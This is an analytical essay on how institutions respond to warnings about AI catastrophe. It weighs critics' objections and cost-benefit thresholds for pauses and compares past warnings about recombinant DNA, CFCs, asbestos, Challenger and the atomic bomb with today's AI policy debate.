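When critics say that researchers are only guessing, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that sceptics are guessing too. A government that lets companies race ahead is betting that the danger is small. She treats the researchers' figures as rough estimates that need urgent further study, and doesn't claim that officials should act on the exact numbers.

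Weak evidence is a stronger reason to reject expensive, irreversible measures than to reject inspections and incident reports, which would produce better evidence. Waiting to learn more makes sense only if the evidence will arrive before the harm and companies will share it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think talk of extinction advertises how powerful a company's product is. Others suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in this case by pushing for rules that smaller rivals can't afford. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025.

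In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1950s grant proposal and argues that it was marketing from the start. The term covers chess programs, translation software and chatbots, which makes buyers think of them as a single technology that can do everything. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) extend this criticism to protesters. They think protesters reinforce the companies' hype and power by treating AI as a single agent. If they are right, even a sincere warning could help to sell AI.

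Coxon gave up unvested shares and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing vested ones, which is evidence against the charge that their warnings were hype. Someone trying to raise a company's valuation would keep the shares and profit from the rise. Coxon did keep some OpenAI equity, but he accused OpenAI as well. Not everyone in the industry talks up the danger, either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, called extinction extremely unlikely.

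The charge of regulatory capture also fits some proposals poorly. California's vetoed bill would have spared small companies, and parts of the industry lobbied hard against it. The charge is more convincing against the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated, which would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. But people who fear extinction opposed that draft because it was too weak.

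A company's motives don't settle whether the danger is real. If Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whatever it believed, officials should disregard its warnings and look at other evidence, such as the survey in which academics and people in industry both gave medians of at least 5%. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, thinks dismissing AI has also done political damage, because the American left has largely abandoned the debate over a technology that could affect billions of people.

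### Why people who fear AI disagree about remedies

Richards and colleagues feared that rules written for a future superintelligence would make it harder to address present harms. For example, restricting the open release of models might stop a dangerous one from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They added that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year.

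Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they put more faith in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They accept that slowing down can provide more time, but criticise people who treat it as the main defence. They also warn against protecting existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

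Resilience would help a great deal if criminals used AI to attack hospitals, but it is harder to see how resilience would stop an AI system that could outwit the hospitals' defenders. The objection to restricting open models doesn't apply to outside audits, which would make AI more transparent.

Under the decision rule, whether to act depends heavily on the remedy. This example values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, as in the earlier comparison of company and society, so L is $8,000 trillion. The other figures are invented.

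| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reporting | $0.1 trillion | 1% | 0.125% |
| A pause that every country joins | $20 trillion | 50% | 0.5% |
| A pause by one country alone | $20 trillion | 0.1% | 250% |

No probability can be above 100%, so with these numbers a country would be wrong to pause alone even if catastrophe were certain. If its pause gave the lead to a less careful developer, r would be negative, and a higher p would make the pause even worse.

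Two officials could therefore both accept the researchers' median of 5% but disagree about a pause, because one expects China to join and the other doesn't. People who take the danger seriously often disagree in this way. Grace and colleagues found that researchers broadly agreed on giving safety research more priority but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Supporters of a halt know that r depends on who takes part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for coordination "encompassing all relevant companies and governments".

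The size of p still matters at the extremes. LeCun's estimate is too low to justify even testing and incident reporting in this example.

Some evidence suggests that experts expect moderate remedies to work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. These counts don't provide a value for r, because a risk that falls from 11% to 9% crosses the 10% threshold with little real change. The definition of catastrophe also included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause.

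### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

Richards and colleagues compared the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so if extinction is an infinite loss, the slightest chance of it would outweigh every other problem. They asked why someone who accepted this wouldn't bomb data centres.

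The objection also applies to a finite loss, if it is large enough. Someone who valued the lives of 40 quadrillion future people at $1 million each could use the rule to justify a worldwide pause even if the odds of catastrophe were one in a billion. But at such odds, a pause might just as easily delay an invention that would have saved all those people from an asteroid. Nobody can say which tiny probability is larger, so the size of the loss is not a reason for or against a pause.

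The main AI warnings don't depend on tiny probabilities or future generations. The table counts only people alive today, and the researchers' median estimate of 5% is well above the threshold for a pause that every country joins. But that conclusion is fairly fragile. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth as many people, the threshold for the pause would rise to 5%, and the median would only just reach it. The threshold for testing and reporting would be only 1.25%.

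Bombing data centres fails the test for a different reason. It could start a war and drive AI development into hiding, so C would be enormous and r might well be negative.

Richards and colleagues also observed that the world spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, because a large one is so unlikely. But an unlikely disaster can justify cheap precautions without becoming a top priority. Governments pay for telescopes to look for asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to change its path.

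### How often alarms prove false

If most past alarms about health and technology were false, officials would have a reason to start with a low p. Hansen and Tickner investigated this for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them supplied by a few authors.

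A case counted as a false alarm if officials had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases qualified: the 1976 flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
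|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Officials never regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms shouldn't stop governments from taking justified precautions. They acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the sample.

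How they chose the cases is a bigger limitation. They began with complaints about overreaction, many from critics of regulation. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for example, covers widely publicized scares that its authors considered closed. The review of these complaints therefore shows that they are often wrong, but it can't show what share of all warnings are true, because the cases weren't a representative sample of warnings.

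Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms also leaves out warnings that officials were right not to act on. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because nobody regulated the vaccine, but it should still count as a false alarm for anyone deciding whether to believe a warning.

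The sociologist Allan Mazur used a sample that didn't depend on complaints about overreaction. He studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had identified, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. But a reviewer of Mazur's work pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that attracted little attention, went unheeded and later proved true.

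Mistakes like the flu programme are also unusually easy to recognise. By the end of the winter, everyone could see that the virus hadn't returned. If countries paused AI development and no catastrophe followed, nobody would know whether the pause had prevented one or been unnecessary.

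## When did institutions act on scientists' warnings in other fields?

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists asked scientists around the world to stop doing two kinds of experiment. The scientists agreed, although the biologists had no evidence that anyone had come to harm. In January 1986 NASA launched a space shuttle the morning after rocket engineers asked it to wait for warmer weather. The engineers had photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on earlier flights.

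Together with the histories of the ozone layer, asbestos and the atomic bomb, these cases suggest that institutions act on a warning mainly when it reaches someone who can act on it and would lose little by acting. Proof of harm seems to matter less. The five cases show that some popular explanations are too simple, but they can't prove a rule because they were chosen for being famous.

### Recombinant DNA

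By 1973 biologists could make recombinant DNA by splicing a gene from one species into the DNA of another. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off some of his work because a colleague worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into these bacteria and endanger laboratory staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

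In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked other scientists to join them in postponing two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

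Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued those rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, and the riskiest required airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

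Congress never made the rules law. It had little need to, because the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money.

The biologists had some unusual advantages. They were giving up experiments they wanted to do themselves, and the letter's signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique. There was also no industry to object, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, until 1976, two years after the letter. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Critics can fairly call the warning a false alarm, though heeding it did little harm.

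### The ozone layer

Four weeks before the biologists' letter appeared, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and the ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

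According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont, the largest CFC producer, responded by asking officials to wait two or three years for more research. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. But it also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

Consumers acted faster than officials. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large companies followed. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, four years after the warning and before anyone had observed the damage. As late as 1986, DuPont could say that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone.

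Manufacturers could easily replace the CFCs in spray cans with other propellants, but refrigerators needed new chemicals. DuPont had identified several by 1980, but they cost more, and customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were legal. Then the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from more than 10% to 2–4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

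In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it, but the hole frightened people as a gradual decline had not. In September 1986 DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFCs. It still saw no immediate hazard, but said it could introduce alternatives in volume within roughly five years, given "the necessary incentives".

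According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont stood to profit from a treaty restricting CFCs. CFCs had become a poor business, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with more factories than they needed. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But the substitutes had no market while the cheaper CFCs were unrestricted, and a treaty would create one.

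DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. This was partly true, since the company's own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer. But DuPont also preferred a treaty to stricter rules that would bind only American producers. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

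Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, agreeing to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole came only after the signing. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Two years later, governments agreed to a full phase-out by 2000. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with halting 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

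The existence of substitutes for CFCs only partly explains why the ozone treaty was possible. The substitutes existed as chemicals in 1980, but companies turned them into products because they expected a treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that companies' decisions about technology also shaped the rules.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that in 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, and that nobody checked the patient's story. They add that a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work the same year, and that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

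Historians disagree about how much officials should have understood. Bartrip (1998) argues in *Too Little Too Late* that there was no compelling medical evidence, and no sustained call for regulation, until the late 1920s. He has a point about hindsight, because officials could easily have missed the few sentences in an inspector's annual report that are easy to find now. But this excuses only the first 30 years of delay. In 1930 a government study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of workers with 20 years or more in the industry, yet Britain's ban on all asbestos did not take effect until 1999.

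Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust controls in 1931. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and officials brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that can result from only a few months of exposure.

Action on asbestos was delayed partly because the diseases it causes take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually becoming less dusty. Companies could therefore always say that the sick had worked in earlier, dustier conditions and that current workers were safe. Nobody could disprove this for decades, and by then conditions had changed again.

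The companies also left most of the cost of asbestos disease to sick workers, their families and health services, so asbestos stayed cheap. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead in the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, but industry cartels slowed their spread. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease and saved 41 billion guilders.

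By the time the asbestos bans came, the industry had much less to lose. Imports into the European Union had fallen from more than 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993.

### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters. In 1985 he warned his managers in writing that they risked "losing a flight" unless a team fixed the joint, according to the Online Ethics Center.

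On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's launch. Cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly, which Boisjoly compared to sealing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

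The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took evidence from nearly everyone on the call. George Hardy of NASA had said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. The data were not clear-cut, since seals had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

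Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers came back and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which nobody could do. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position and supported the launch "to accommodate a major customer".

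The launch director and three other senior officials testified that nobody had told them about the objections. The launch director said he would have waited for warmer weather. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, far longer than the delay the engineers had asked for.

### Szilard's letter and Szilard's petition

The physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about atomic bombs twice, with opposite results. In the summer of 1939 he feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. He first turned to Albert Einstein because Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium, as the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020) recounts. They wrote instead to President Roosevelt, and Einstein signed the letter on 2 August. It urged the United States to stockpile uranium ore and start its own research, according to Time.

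Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, took Einstein's letter to the White House on 11 October 1939. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history from the US Energy Department, says Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. By 19 October Roosevelt had set up a committee.

The committee was a small response to the letter. HistoryNet reports that the administration approved only $6,000 for experiments over the next few months. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the letter made much difference to when the United States got a bomb. By early 1941 the committee thought a bomb was possible but a long way off. A British study then concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed, and the full project began in 1942.

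By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard wanted to restrain the project he had helped start. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard told Edward Teller in a covering letter that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", although he expected Truman to decide largely on practical grounds.

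General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. He received it himself and held it until August. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. But the petition might have failed even if Truman had read it, because the government's scientific advisers had already said they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

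### What separated action from inaction

| Warning | Who gave it, and how | Remedy requested | Who stood to lose | Was there an alternative? | Visible harm at the time? | Time to binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading researchers, in a journal | Defer two types of experiment and write guidelines | Researchers, who lost time | Yes, safer experiments | No | 2 years |
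| Ozone, 1974 | Two chemists, in a journal | Curb the use of CFCs | Chemical companies | Yes for spray cans, later for refrigerators | No, until 1985 | 4 years for US aerosols, 13 for a treaty |
| Asbestos, 1898 | A factory inspector, in an official report | Little detail at first | Asbestos companies | For some uses by the 1940s, most by the 1970s | Yes | 33 years for dust rules, about a century for a ban |
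| Challenger, 1986 | Contractor's engineers, in a conference call | No launch below 53°F | NASA's schedule and Thiokol's standing with it | Yes, a warmer day | Leaking seals, but no injuries | None before the launch |
| Szilard's letter, 1939 | Einstein, through the president's friend | Secure uranium and start research | Almost nobody | Not applicable | No | 11 weeks for a committee, about 3 years for a bomb project |
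| Szilard's petition, 1945 | 70 project staff, through the army | Publish surrender terms before using the bomb | Officials who wanted to use it | Yes, publishing terms first | No, the bomb was unused | Never |

In these cases, visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for institutions to act. The NIH, Roosevelt and the American officials who banned CFC aerosols all acted without it, while asbestos workers died for decades before governments did much. Visible harm can still make a difference, as when the ozone hole helped to restart stalled negotiations.

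A warning with a specific remedy can also fail if it has to go through someone whose own project would suffer. Boisjoly and his colleagues gave NASA an exact temperature, but the managers on the call were responsible for the boosters. Szilard's petition set a clear condition, but it didn't get past Groves, who was responsible for the bomb. Sachs, by contrast, spoke directly to the president, and Berg wrote to people who could stop their own experiments without asking anyone.

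Much of the remaining difference comes from how much each group stood to lose by acting. The biologists lost some time, Roosevelt spent very little at first, and DuPont expected to make money. Asbestos companies had a profitable product, and other people bore most of the harm it caused. Challenger fits this pattern less well, because NASA had far less to lose from a short delay than from the loss of a shuttle.

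The burden of proof also mattered. The biologists stopped until someone had assessed the danger. But Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the rocket would fail, and critics of asbestos had to prove that the latest, cleaner factories were still killing people.

These conditions are easy to find in hindsight. With six warnings and about as many possible explanations, a historian could make almost any theory fit. The sample also leaves out forgotten warnings.

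### How AI compares

A warning about one AI model can now reach someone able to act on it. Dario Amodei and Andy Jassy took concerns about particular models directly to officials in 2026, and OpenAI's executives halted training themselves. But an ordinary researcher may still have to report to a manager whose launch the warning would delay, as Thiokol's engineers did. The outside auditors and independent board committees in the September accord could let researchers bypass that manager, if the companies set them up.

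In 1976, the NIH had power over most of the biologists because they depended on it for funding. Nobody has that kind of power to deal with the danger of superintelligence in general. Anthropic, for example, gets its money from customers and investors, so no agency can control it by refusing a grant.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is how much it would cost companies to act. CFCs were a marginal product for DuPont, while frontier models are almost the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Berg and his colleagues called for their moratorium before there was an industry, but most of the prominent AI warnings came after ChatGPT had created a very large one. AI looks more like asbestos in this respect, since companies would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

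Nobody has a safe version of superintelligence to sell, but a lab with the best methods for controlling its models could profit from a law requiring such methods, as DuPont profited from the ozone treaty by selling substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. Maxwell and Briscoe call an alliance between environmentalists and companies that profit from regulation a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Critics of the AI companies would call a similar alliance regulatory capture. But a rule can enrich a company and still benefit the public, as the ozone treaty did, and Congress later taxed away some of DuPont's windfall.

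The small number of leading AI companies should help, because a few companies can negotiate and watch each other more easily than thousands can. Fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated CFC production, and about as many American labs train the most capable AI models.

However, governments were not competing to make CFCs for military advantage. Such competition can make a government respond quickly to a warning by building the dangerous technology first. Roosevelt responded to the prospect of a German bomb by starting work on an American one, and Scott Bessent drew a similar conclusion about AI and China. The German project never came close to producing a weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Szilard had good reason to worry in 1939, but his mistake shows why it is important to keep checking how close a rival is.

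Rivalry also makes a moratorium hard to verify. While Western biologists were observing their moratorium, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger. CFC producers could count the tonnes they made and already had a reliable system for reporting them. AI labs can't yet agree on a score for capability; Jared Kaplan, for example, has objected to using perplexity. A precise number can also mislead. Britain's 1969 limit on asbestos dust set a number of fibres per cubic metre of air but took no account of cancer. A researcher later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis even at the permitted level.

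Weak first rules are sometimes strengthened later. The Montreal Protocol first required a 50% cut in CFCs, and within three years governments had agreed to a full phase-out. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules stayed almost unchanged for 38 years. The protocol required governments to reassess its limits at least every four years, and the largest CFC producer had begun investing in substitutes. The asbestos rules required no such review, and the asbestos companies had little reason to want one. The companies that signed the AI accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but nobody outside those companies can use the accord to make them adopt stricter ones.
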